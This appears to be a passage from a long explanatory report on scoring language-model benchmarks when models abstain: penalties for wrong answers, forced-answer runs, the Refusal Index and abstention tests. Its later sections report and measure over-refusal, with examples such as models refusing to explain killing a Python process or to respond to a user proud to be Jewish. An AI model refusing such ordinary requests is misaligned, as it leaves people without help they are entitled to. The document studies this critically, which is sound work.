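| 3 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 46 | Claude Opus 5.5 (xhigh), 66% | Command A+, 14% |

A different model leads each column. Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy and net score imply that it was wrong on about 22% of the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and hallucination rate imply that it was right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%. Fable therefore gave about 9 more right answers per 100 questions and about 17 more wrong ones, and it would overtake Carbon on net score if the penalty for a wrong answer were below roughly half a point. The choice between them depends on how harmful a wrong answer is, as it did for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet two years earlier.

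Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but was not in the top three on net score. At that rate, it would have been in the top three if it had answered more than about 49% of the questions correctly, so its accuracy must have been well below Fable's.

MiniCPM5-1B no longer leads the third column, possibly because Artificial Analysis has not run it on the new questions. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-1B* listed no score for the model on the company's composite index, which includes version 1.1. The standings also predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, whose releases Artificial Analysis reported on 17 and 18 November.

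### Whether right-or-wrong grading teaches models to guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that the choice of score affects how developers train models, as well as how the models rank. Their explanation of hallucination has two parts. The first concerns pretraining, in which a model learns the patterns of a large body of text. They prove that a pretrained model will generally produce some false statements even if the text contains none. Their proof uses the fact that any text generator can also serve as a classifier that sorts plausible statements into valid and invalid ones. The generator's error rate is at least about twice the classifier's. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a classifier cannot judge the ones it has not learned. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

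The second part explains why later training does not remove these errors. Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing, so developers who select models by these scores will tend to favour those that guess. Kalai and his co-authors argue that adding a few hallucination tests would not help much, because the many right-or-wrong tests would outweigh them. Instead, they want evaluators to change the scoring of the leading benchmarks, including SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix software.

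They propose stating a confidence target *t* in the prompt and telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. The prompt also states that a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and "I don't know" earns zero. This is the penalty score with its threshold announced in advance. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. For a target of 0.75, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3, the figure used in UNU's *Why AI keeps making up facts*.

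Kalai and his co-authors give two reasons for stating the penalty in the prompt. First, the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, which varies between users and applications, so developers are unlikely to agree on a hidden one. Stating the penalty makes grading objective even when the number is arbitrary. Second, no single model is best at every hidden penalty, because how often a model should skip questions depends on the penalty. If the penalty is stated, one model could adjust to it and be best at every level, an ability they call "behavioral calibration". An evaluator can test for this by running the same questions at several stated penalties and comparing the accuracy and error rates.

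*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adopts the argument and names eight widely cited benchmarks that grade this way. Abbott, however, responded to OpenAI's summary with "I don't buy it" in *"Why language models hallucinate" — according to OpenAI*.

The SimpleQA results suggest that benchmark incentives explain at most part of how often models skip questions. Anthropic and OpenAI both competed on right-or-wrong leaderboards, yet Claude 3 Haiku skipped 75% of the questions and GPT-4o mini skipped 1%. Other choices in training must have a large effect on how often a model skips.

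More recent results fit the argument better. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy on all questions rose by four points. The rise in accuracy matters because a model could also lower its hallucination rate by skipping questions it would have got right. The improvement came after benchmarks such as AA-Omniscience had begun to penalize wrong answers. But the two models presumably differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show that the penalty caused the improvement. A better test would be to train two copies of one model, changing only the scoring rule.

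### Whether models can follow a stated penalty

A stated penalty helps only if a model can estimate its chance of being right and act on the estimate. Wei and his co-authors tested models' estimates by asking for a best guess and a confidence between 0% and 100%. Accuracy rose with stated confidence but stayed well below it, so the models were consistently overconfident. The researchers also asked each question 100 times and recorded how often the most common answer came up. By this measure, o1-preview was fairly well calibrated, because the frequency of its most common answer roughly equaled its accuracy.

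Overconfidence sharply lowers a model's score when the penalty for wrong answers is large. Suppose the target is 75%, so each wrong answer loses 3 points, and a model answers questions on which it reports 80% confidence but is right only 60% of the time. It scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points per answer on average. The model followed the instruction but would have scored higher by skipping them all.

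The second ability may need special training. Developers can train a model by rewarding correct answers and penalizing errors, but the model then learns one fixed attitude to risk. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) recounts that Wu and colleagues tried to train models on targets stated in the prompt and reported that the models did not learn to behave differently at different targets. The 2026 paper proposes a new training method that it claims solves this problem. Until other researchers confirm this, an evaluator should not assume that a model will adjust to a penalty just because the prompt states one.

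*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a test that can separate the two abilities. The system prompt gives the points for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and only the size of the penalty changes between runs. One version of the prompt also asks the model to state its confidence, so an evaluator can check each decision against the threshold. With a penalty of 3, a model that reports 60% confidence should abstain. If it answers anyway, it has failed to act on its own estimate, whether or not the estimate was accurate.

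### Penalties in human examinations

Kalai and his co-authors modelled their proposal on human exams. Their examples of tests that penalize wrong answers, or once did, are India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance exams, the American AMC mathematics competitions, and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE. The instructions for these exams include the scoring rule, so candidates can work out when a guess is worthwhile.

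On a multiple-choice test, an examiner can set the penalty for wrong answers so that blind guessing gains nothing on average. With *k* options, a blind guess has a 1/*k* chance of being right, so a penalty of 1/(*k* − 1) points brings its average score to zero. For five options, the penalty is a quarter of a point. Free-text questions such as SimpleQA's have no fixed number of options, so an evaluator can't calculate the penalty this way and has to base it on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

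Willingness to guess affects scores even with a neutral penalty. Suppose two candidates take a 100-question test with five options per question. Both know 60 answers and can narrow each of the other 40 questions to two options. The bolder candidate guesses on all 40, and the cautious one leaves them blank.

| Penalty | Bolder candidate's expected score | Cautious candidate's score |
|---|---|---|
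| 0 | 80 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 75 | 60 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 20 | 60 |

The two candidates know the same amount, but their scores are equal only when the penalty is 1 point, because a guess with an even chance then gains nothing on average. With a penalty of a quarter of a point, the cautious candidate loses 15 points by passing up informed guesses as if they were blind ones. With a penalty of 3 points, the bolder candidate loses 40 by ignoring the penalty.

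If wrong answers carry no penalty, the examiner can remove this difference by telling everyone to answer every question. Epoch AI's guessing prompt does the same for language models. A test of whether a model skips questions when it should needs a penalty, and the evaluator should state it in the prompt. In either case, if the evaluator publishes *C*, *I* and *N*, readers can apply a penalty that fits their own use, but they cannot tell from those counts how the model would have answered if it had been told that penalty.

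## Comparing models that skip different questions

When two models skip different questions, their attempted accuracies measure performance on different sets of questions. Suppose Model A answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 50 right, so its attempted accuracy is 50%. Model B answers only the 40 questions that are easiest for it and gets 30 right, so its attempted accuracy is 75%. If Model A got 34 of those same 40 questions right, or 85%, it was more accurate than Model B on the questions they both answered. Its attempted accuracy is still 25 points lower because it also answered 60 harder questions.

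To find out which model knows more, an evaluator has to estimate how each would have done on the questions it skipped.

### The range of possible scores

Let *q* be the share of its skipped questions that a model would get right if it had to answer them. If its other answers stay the same, its accuracy with no skipping is

**forced accuracy = (*C* + *qN*) / *T***

Forced accuracy ranges from all-question accuracy, if every forced answer would be wrong (*q* = 0), to all-question accuracy plus the share of questions skipped, if every forced answer would be right (*q* = 1). The table gives both limits, in per cent, for some of the SimpleQA results from Wei and colleagues and, in the last two rows, for the SimpleQA Verified results from Haas and colleagues.

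| Model | Attempted accuracy | Lowest possible forced accuracy | Highest possible forced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.6 | 38.2 | 39.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44.5 | 28.9 | 63.9 |
| o1-preview | 47.0 | 42.7 | 51.9 |
| o1-mini | 11.3 | 8.1 | 36.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.6 | 5.1 | 80.4 |
| GPT-5 | 53.8 | 50.9 | 56.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 54.1 | 19.2 | 83.7 |

The lowest possible score for o1-preview is above the highest possible score for GPT-4o, so o1-preview would have scored higher however either model had answered the questions it skipped. For the same reason, GPT-4o would have scored higher than o1-mini.

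The range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet contains the whole range for GPT-4o, so we can't tell from these scores which model knew more. Claude would have tied GPT-4o if it had got between 27% and 29% of its skipped questions right, depending on how GPT-4o would have done on the few it skipped. If Claude had skipped questions at random, it would have got about 44.5% of them right, the same as on the questions it attempted, and scored higher than GPT-4o. It would have scored lower if it had skipped mainly questions it didn't know the answers to.

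*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, 2023) treats skipped questions as missing data and calls the score a classifier would get without the option to abstain its "counterfactual score". Ordinary results can reveal this score only if abstaining is partly random and the test data are independent of the training data. A classifier that always skips the same questions could do arbitrarily badly on them without anyone finding out. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a model that declines a question nine times may answer it the tenth time. Repeated runs can therefore narrow the range of possible scores, but they provide no information about the model's accuracy on questions it declines every time.

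### Scoring only the questions both models attempted

An evaluator who has the label for each question can compare two models on the questions both attempted. This removes the problem in the opening example and needs no new runs.

But comparing two models only on the questions both attempted favours the one that attempted fewer, because it largely determines which questions are included. GPT-4o attempted 99% of SimpleQA and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 65%, so both attempted at least 64% of the questions, which is almost exactly the set Claude attempted. Suppose one model can correctly answer only the 50 history questions on a test, and another only the 50 chemistry questions. The first attempts only the history questions, while the second guesses when it can't answer and gets all the history wrong. Each can answer 50 questions correctly, but on the questions both attempted, the first scores 100% and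 the second 0%.

The set of questions that all the models attempted can also be very small. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 each attempted about a third of SimpleQA Verified, so the questions they both attempted could make up anywhere from none to about a third of the test. Adding another model can shrink the set further and may change how the other models rank.

### Error rate at each attempt rate

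Another approach is to compare the models at the same attempt rate. Machine learning researchers studied this long before language models, under the names selective prediction and classification with a reject option. *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019) credits the first work to Chow, who derived the best confidence threshold for rejecting a case. El-Yaniv and Wiener objected that the right penalty for a rejection is often hard to quantify, as is the right penalty for a wrong answer. They studied the trade-off between risk (the error rate on the cases a system answers) and coverage (the share of cases it answers) without assigning any penalties.

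To draw a risk-coverage curve, the evaluator collects an answer and a confidence value for every question, sorts the questions from most to least confident, and calculates the error rate for the top 20%, the top 40% and so on. The table shows these error rates for two invented models.

| Share of questions answered | Error rate of model A | Error rate of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.0% | 30.0% |
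| 40% | 12.5% | 32.5% |
| 60% | 21.7% | 33.3% |
| 80% | 32.5% | 35.0% |
| 100% | 43.0% | 36.0% |

Model B gets 64% of all questions right, compared with 57% for model A. But model A's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones much better, so it makes fewer errors at any attempt rate up to 80%. A SimpleQA result gives only one point on each model's curve, the error rate at the model's attempt rate in that test.

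The method works well for image classifiers, which produce a score for every label. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) let the user set an error rate and had the classifier reject as many images as necessary to meet it. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the classifier answered almost 60% of the test with a guarantee, at 99.9% probability, that the correct label would be missing from its top five guesses at most 2% of the time. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) built the reject option into the network and trained it for a coverage that the user specifies.

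A language model that says "I don't know" gives neither an answer nor a usable confidence value, so the evaluator has to ask for both. Uniform overconfidence does no harm, because the curve depends only on the order of the questions, but tied confidence values are a problem. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) asked models for their confidence, and more than 73% of the predictions came with the maximum value, although only 40% to 69% were accurate. An evaluator cannot sort those predictions, and so cannot tell which ones a more cautious version of the model would have kept. Even with good confidence values, two models at 60% coverage may be answering different questions.

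### Forcing an answer

The most direct way to narrow the range is a forced-answer run, in which the evaluator tells the model to answer the questions it skipped. The fraction of those questions it then answers correctly is an estimate of *q*. Epoch AI's guessing prompt has the same purpose but applies to the whole test from the start.

Forced accuracy includes lucky guesses. This matters little for questions such as SimpleQA's, where a blind guess is rarely right. On a multiple-choice test with four options, however, a model would get about a quarter of its skipped questions right by guessing. The model may also keep declining, which makes the estimate too low if the evaluator counts those replies as wrong. Finally, the new instruction could change how well the model answers, so its forced answers may differ from those it would have given under the original instruction.

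### The Refusal Index

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed use of forced answers, to measure how well a model chooses what to skip. The paper's Refusal Index is the rank correlation between a model's probability of skipping a question and its probability of getting the question wrong. It would be 1 if the model were always more likely to skip the questions it was more likely to get wrong, and 0 if its skipping had nothing to do with its errors. The index concerns questions a model does not know the answer to, and Pan and colleagues warn that it may not suit safety refusals.

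A single reply does not reveal a probability, so they estimate the correlation from two passes. In the first pass, the model may return "UNANSWERED". In the second, it gets only the questions it skipped, with ten worked examples that all contain answers and an instruction to always answer. If it still does not answer a question, that question counts as wrong. Each question then falls into one of four groups: attempted and right, attempted and wrong, skipped and right when forced, or skipped and wrong when forced.

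Let *r* be the share of questions skipped and *μ* the share that are wrong once the model has answered everything. Pan and his co-authors assume that each question has two hidden scores, one for the tendency to skip it and one for the tendency to get it wrong, which follow normal distributions and have a correlation of *ρ*. The model skips a question if the skipping score is above Φ⁻¹(1 − *r*) and gets it wrong if the error score is above Φ⁻¹(1 − *μ*), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. They find the *ρ* that makes the four observed counts most likely and convert it into a rank correlation:

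**Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(*ρ*/2)**

Suppose a model attempts 500 of 1,000 questions and gets 250 right, then gets 100 of the other 500 right when forced to answer. Then *r* is 0.5, *μ* is 0.65, *ρ* is about 0.49, and the index is about 0.47. If the model had got 250 of the skipped questions right, the index would be 0, because whether it skipped a question would have been unrelated to whether it could answer correctly.

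Pan and his co-authors tested 16 models, counting Qwen3-32B with and without its reasoning mode as two. The table gives the SimpleQA results for eight of them. All values except the index are percentages. The range of forced accuracy follows from the two columns before it.

| Model | All-question accuracy | Skipped | Range of forced accuracy | Attempted accuracy | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
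| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9 | 85 | 9–94 | 58 | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2 | 93 | 2–95 | 37 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5 | 74 | 5–79 | 20 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16 | 50 | 16–66 | 32 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 | 42 | 19–61 | 32 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34 | 6 | 34–40 | 36 | 0.28 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 5 | 71 | 5–76 | 17 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 41 | 8–49 | 14 | 0.12 |

Skipping often is different from choosing well which questions to skip. GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen2.5-72B skipped similar shares of the questions and got the same share right overall, but Qwen was much better at choosing which ones to skip. Accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in the index between models. The developer mattered more, with the two Claude models at the top and the Gemini and GPT-4.1 models in the lower half.

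The index can also be used to estimate forced accuracy, because the fitted correlation reproduces the four counts. The estimate is about 25% for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 35% for GPT-4.1. Claude would have been right on roughly one in five of the questions it skipped, compared with 58% of those it attempted. Rounding and sampling error could move Claude's figure by about four points either way, too little to close the gap. GPT-4.1 would therefore have answered more questions correctly if neither model had skipped any, although its attempted accuracy was 22 points lower.

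The same formula gives a rough comparison of the two models from 2024. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an index of 0.52, like the two Claude models in the table, it would have scored about 33% with no skipping, compared with at least 38.2% for GPT-4o. It would match GPT-4o only if its index were below roughly 0.3. GPT-4o would therefore probably score higher if neither model skipped questions. This isn't proven, because the 0.52 comes from other models and a different prompt, and the formula relies on the normal-curve assumption.

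### How stable the index is

A measure of how well a model chooses which questions to answer should not change when the evaluator asks the model to be more careful. To test this, Pan and his co-authors wrote four versions of the first prompt. None of the ten worked examples in the boldest version showed skipping, while six did in the most cautious version. On five models, the standard deviation of the index across the four prompts averaged 9% of its mean. The equivalent figures were 19% for attempted accuracy, 22% for the F-score and 31% for all-question accuracy. Gemma-3-12B was the exception, with a variation of 23% in its index. Its main result is also unreliable, because the printed value of 0.25 lies outside its confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.19.

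They also checked whether changing the prompt changed the answers. For each pair of prompts, including the forced-answer prompt, they counted how often the model's two answers were both right or both wrong, using only questions it had answered under both prompts. Agreement was above 90%. For a model such as GPT-4.1, which was right on 36% of its attempts, unrelated answers would agree only about 54% of the time, so agreement above 90% would be good evidence that the prompts had little effect. But for a model that was right on only 6%, as Gemma-3-12B was, unrelated answers would agree about 89% of the time. The check also leaves out the questions a model answers only when told to, which matter most for a forced-answer run.

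Pan and colleagues' test of the normal-curve assumption is weaker. They compared it with three other ways of linking skipping to errors, and it fitted best on average. But once *r* and *μ* are fixed, the four counts leave only one number to fit, and most curves with one adjustable parameter can match it. The stability across prompts is better support, and so is a comparison in which they asked each question 100 times and recorded how often the model answered. A ranking score based on those frequencies had a correlation of 85% with the index, which needs at most two replies per question.

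The index needs about 25% more questions than attempted accuracy or the F-score to be equally stable. It also measures only how well a model orders questions, so a model that knows almost nothing can have a high index. Claude 3.5 Haiku came close to being such a model on this test. Evaluators therefore still have to report accuracy alongside the index.

### Separate internal signals for refusing and being right

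Forced accuracy would be the best measure of a model's knowledge if forcing an answer brought out facts that the model contained but had not given. If it only produced guesses, the skipped questions would add little to the score. Kazei (2026) studied this in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* by examining the internals of models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters.

Kazei recorded each model's internal state, a long list of numbers, just before the first word of its reply. It then used a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from this state whether the model would answer correctly. A probe can succeed just by detecting features of the question, such as a recent year that makes it hard. Kazei therefore gave other classifiers only the question's text and labels such as its subject, and counted only the probe's advantage over the best of them as evidence about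 the model.

In Llama 3.2 3B, the probe beat the best of these classifiers by 25 percentage points on one set of trivia questions and by 21 on another. The advantage was still 21 and 18 points after Kazei removed refusals, which count as not correct, so most of it did not come from detecting them. A probe for refusals beat its own baseline by 18 and 25 points. This model therefore had separate readable signals for whether it was about to refuse and whether its answer would be right. In Qwen3-1.7B, the advantage for correctness was only 4 and 10 points. The larger Qwen3-4B did about as poorly on the one set Kazei tried it on, so size does not explain the difference. Kazei suspects the difference comes from a stage in Llama's training that taught it to refuse questions it tended to get confidently wrong.

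Kazei then changed Qwen3-1.7B's internal state to push it away from refusing. On 30 questions that the model had refused, the new answers were mostly wrong. A mild push produced 16 wrong answers, 2 right ones and 12 continued refusals, while a stronger push produced 23 wrong answers and still only 2 right ones. At least 93% of the model's originally correct answers stayed correct.

This suggests that *q* can be close to zero, but the test made that result likely. Every question Qwen3-1.7B refused was about events after its training data ended, so it would rarely have known the answer. Claude Sonnet 4's *q* of about one in five shows that a larger model can skip a fair number of questions it could answer. Kazei's reference answers are also uncertain, since 400 of the 784 questions had not been verified, and an automated audit flagged 22 of those for wrong answers or false premises.

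### Questions that a model should not answer

The skipped questions discussed so far all had answers, so skipping one meant giving up a chance of being right. For some questions, though, declining is the correct response, and forcing a model to answer would measure nothing useful. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without saying what the dog weighs.

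AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They include questions with false premises, missing details, out-of-date information or no known answer. The researchers made some of them by taking problems from standard mathematics and science tests and deleting everything before the final question in each problem. The datasets also contain answerable questions, so an evaluator can detect a model that abstains from everything. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains.

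The researchers tested 20 models. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing details, and larger versions of Llama did hardly better than smaller ones. Training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse. Abstention was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, than in the models their developers had started from. It fell even on mathematics and science, where the reasoning models were otherwise more accurate. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy further but left abstention the same or worse. The models often mentioned the uncertainty in their written reasoning but gave a definite answer anyway.

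A grading model labeled the abstentions, and it matched human labels on only 88% of a sample, so its errors could hide small differences between models. But the researchers also tested checkpoints of one model, Tülu 3, and found that it abstained less after the training stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. This is stronger evidence about training than a comparison of two finished models, because the checkpoints came from the same training run. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

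*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, September 2026) found the same pattern in more models. It compared reasoning models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, from six families, with versions trained only to follow instructions. The reasoning models did worse at abstaining than at answering, while the instruction-following versions did better at abstaining. On questions with missing information, the reasoning models identified the gap within at most about the first quarter of their reasoning, then kept reasoning. People in a comparison experiment, 83 of whom passed its attention checks, spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones and recognised them more reliably than the models did.

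The problem seems correctable. Tsvilodub and colleagues retrained four of the models with a reward that penalised reasoning after the model had determined whether information was missing. Abstention performance rose by 14.7% on average and the reasoning became 44% shorter, with little loss on answerable questions.

### Telling ignorance from a faulty question

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) notes that AbstentionBench sorts questions only into answerable and unanswerable. The benchmark therefore marks a model down for abstaining too much when it declines an answerable question because it does not know the answer. On SimpleQA, the same reply would be a sign of good judgement.

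The same difficulty affects the most recent test, which covers several leading models from 2026. For *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 194 multiple-choice questions based on research papers on the Arctic. They gave eight models two versions of each question. One version offered the correct answer, three wrong ones and an option to abstain. The other replaced the correct answer with a fourth wrong one, so abstaining was the only correct choice. Each model answered each version three times.

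When the correct answer was available, GPT-5.6 Sol abstained 0.2% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 63.0%. This fits the lower hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis measured for Astra. Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average across the eight models. The two largest increases, 11.1 points for Astra and 10.8 for Claude Fable 5.1, were the only statistically significant ones.

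Astra abstained correctly about 74% of the time in the second version, but it would have abstained in most of those cases even if a correct option had been present. The 74% alone therefore doesn't show that Astra is good at noticing when no option is right. Astra also had the highest combined accuracy, 54.1%, but a model that always abstained would score 50%, because abstaining is the right choice in half the cases.

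Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention in the first version as a mistake. But the questions are obscure, and abstaining is reasonable in both versions when a model does not know the answer. Such a model also has no reason to abstain more in the second version, because it cannot tell that the right option is gone. The small average increase in abstentions could therefore mean that the models did not detect the change, or that they never knew the answers. Running the first version without the option to abstain would help to distinguish these explanations, because an evaluator could then look only at the questions each model gets right.

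Muhamed and colleagues had built a similar safeguard into RefusalBench in 2025. In its single-document test, they started from 100 questions that every leading model they evaluated could answer from an accompanying passage. They then used 176 kinds of edit to introduce a defect into the question or passage, such as a contradiction or a missing fact. A model was supposed to answer despite a slight defect, but to refuse and give the right reason if the defect was more serious. Because these models could answer the original questions, a failure on an edited version was probably due to the defect.

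Claude Sonnet 4 did best on this test, refusing for the right reason in 73.0% of the cases that called for a refusal. When the questions came with several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and the best model on those questions, DeepSeek-R1, reached 47.4%. GPT-4o missed 4.3% of the necessary refusals on the single-document test, but it refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered.

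## How refusals and "I am only a language model" replies distort the scores

Training can make a model decline questions it could answer, and the effect on its scores depends on which questions it declines. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right if it answered them all, but it responds to 30 of them by saying it is only a language model and cannot help. The table shows its scores if those 30 questions are as hard as the rest, harder, or easier.

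| The 30 disclaimed questions | Number it would have got right | Right answers in its 70 attempts | All-question accuracy | Attempted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 18 | 42 | 42% | 60% |
| Hard | 9 | 51 | 51% | 73% |
| Easy | 27 | 33 | 33% | 47% |

All-question accuracy is too low in every case, because the model loses a right answer each time it disclaims a question it could answer. Attempted accuracy equals the true 60% only in the first case. If a model would get *K* of *T* questions right, but disclaims *D* questions, *d* of which it would have got right, its attempted accuracy is (*K* − *d*) / (*T* − *D*). This equals *K*/*T* only when *d*/*D* = *K*/*T*, which means the model would have done as well on the disclaimed questions as on the whole test.

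When a model declines easy questions, both of its scores can mislead. A rival that answers all 100 questions and gets 50 right scores higher than this model on all questions (50% to 33%) and on attempted questions (50% to 47%), but it would score ten points lower if neither model declined any. The evaluator sees only how many questions each model attempted and got right, and cannot tell from the scores alone whether the declined questions were easy.

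### Where the two habits come from

After pretraining, a model mostly continues whatever text it receives. Developers turn it into an assistant in a second stage, called post-training. They first train it on pairs of requests and good replies, some of which are refusals, and then reward the replies that people or another model rate higher.

Von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, collected more than 8,600 refusals from public post-training datasets and sorted them into 16 categories, which fall into two groups. In "should not" refusals, the model declines because the request would break a law, invade someone's privacy or produce something harmful. In "cannot" refusals, the model lacks a skill, information or a way to receive or produce the material, or the request makes no sense. Self-disclaimers belong to the second group. The groups overlap, since a text-only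 model could decline to draw a violent picture for either reason. The leading developers keep most of their training data private, so the public datasets are only indirect evidence of what commercial models learn from.

Models refuse some harmless questions because their training examples show which requests to refuse without stating the rule that separates them from similar harmless ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). The request contains "kill" and the name of an animal, so a model that has learned to react to such words may refuse it. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, reviews research on models' internals that found the signal for refusing is separate from the model's assessment of whether a request is harmful. A model could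 therefore refuse a request it internally represents as harmless.

The form of the training examples may add to the problem. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that most refusals in a sample from a public safety-training dataset put the refusal before the reason. A model trained on these learns to commit to answering or refusing before writing anything about the request.

Self-disclaimers can also become false when the situation they describe changes. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) quotes replies in which ChatGPT tells undergraduates that it cannot browse the web, run code or see an essay they have not pasted in. Whether such a statement is true depends on the tools and files the model has. Developers write the training examples before anyone sets up a test, so a model may repeat a limitation that no longer applies.

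### How often models refuse harmless requests

Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests over-refusal. The first dedicated test, XSTest, from 2023, has 250 safe prompts worded like unsafe ones. OR-Bench followed in 2024 with 80,000 prompts of the same kind.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports results for 21 open-weight models on these and two other sets. Most of the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are best treated as historical. On OR-Bench, the share of harmless prompts refused ranged from 0.26% for a small DeepSeek model to 40.70% for Airavata, an Indian model. Llama-3-8B refused 11.12%, including a request for help setting up a website for debate about free speech.

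Mentions of particular groups of people trigger many of these refusals. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, compared with 8.61% of all harmless prompts in the dataset. When a user wrote of being proud to be Jewish, Llama-3-8B declined to respond, saying its reply might seem discriminatory. On a test that covers many subjects, refusals like these would lower a model's scores much more in some subjects than in others.

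Across 21 models, how often a model refused harmless prompts had almost no correlation with how often it complied with harmful ones (−0.03), although with so few models, a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible. Airavata refused harmless prompts most often but still complied with 11.70% of the harmful ones, so frequent refusal does not guarantee safety.

Comparisons between finished models cannot isolate the effect of safety training, because the models differ in many other ways. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) gives better evidence, because it starts from one model and adds different kinds of safety training. The original model refused 53% of 1,000 harmless prompts, the version trained with the paper's own method refused 66%, and a version trained with an existing method refused 99%. The two trained versions resisted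 harmful requests about equally well, so the existing method's extra refusals added little safety. The prompts come from a part of OR-Bench that its makers selected for being refused by widely used models, so these rates don't measure how often the models refuse in ordinary use.

Newer models do much better on the old tests. In August 2026, Jordan sent prompts from ten public sets to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and counted a response as a refusal only if two judge models from other developers agreed. Jordan logged blocks by separate classifiers apart from refusals. Current frontier models refused one to seven of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest (0.4% to 2.8%), but 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer set of prompts that look unsafe but are not. XSTest has been public for three years and developers may have trained their models on prompts like those in it, so the low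 refusal rates on XSTest do not show that over-refusal has gone away.

Refusal rates in a specialised field can be far higher. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same 141 questions about protein design, in a benchmark called RefusalBench that is unrelated to Muhamed and colleagues' test of the same name. A third of the questions concerned ordinary human proteins, and the rest concerned proteins from more dangerous organisms. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. In a smaller run with four other system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a question), the refusal rates of three models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon changed by 27 to 87 percentage points, so their rate under one system prompt is a poor guide to their rate under another. The rates of two Anthropic models changed by less than 7 points, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign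 that the company's interface, rather than the model, produces most of those refusals.

Programming questions are mostly harmless, but models still leave some unanswered. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models about 40,000 programming questions each and counted the software packages they invented. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate as a share of the packages it named (5.02%) but the lowest as a share of all its replies (2.15%). It ranked so differently on the two measures mainly because it declined or gave no usable code on 31.51% of the questions, and a reply without code cannot contain an invented package. Churilov ran this model at its lowest reasoning setting and counted empty replies as refusals, so the 31.51% does not measure only what the model had learned to decline.

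### Whether models decline the easy questions or the hard ones

If a model mainly declines questions whose answers it does not know, its scores resemble the hard case in the example. Claude Sonnet 4 fitted this pattern in Pan and colleagues' forced-answer test, but that test measured admissions of ignorance. Safety refusals may not fit the pattern, because they depend on a question's subject, which can be sensitive without being difficult.

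*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) found that two small models could correctly answer about the same share of the questions they tended to refuse as of other questions. This matches the typical case, in which accuracy on attempted questions is about right.

The refused questions can also be easy ones, at least when a filter does the refusing. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) found that the model got 79.7% of all questions right on a medical licensing test and 96.6% of those it answered. All three comparison models correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions it missed, most of which it had refused. Skipping easy questions could hardly lower attempted accuracy, which was already close to 100%, so the refusals almost entirely affected all-question accuracy.

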